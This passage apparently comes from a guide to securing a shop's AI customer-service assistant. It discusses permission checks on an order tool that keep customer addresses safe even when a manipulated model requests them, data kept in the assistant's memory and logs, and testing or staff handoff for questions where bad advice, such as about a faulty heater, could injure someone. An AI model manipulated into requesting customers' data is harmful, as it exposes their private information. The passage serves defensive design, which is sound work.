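A permission check on the order tool would similarly protect customers' data, whatever data a manipulated model requested. The shop would still have to check other places where addresses might be stored, such as the assistant's memory and logs.

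Some harms come from the assistant's reply itself. If a customer follows dangerous advice about a faulty heater, limits on refunds or orders won't prevent the injury. The shop has to keep testing the assistant's answers to questions where bad advice could cause harm, or have it pass those questions to staff.
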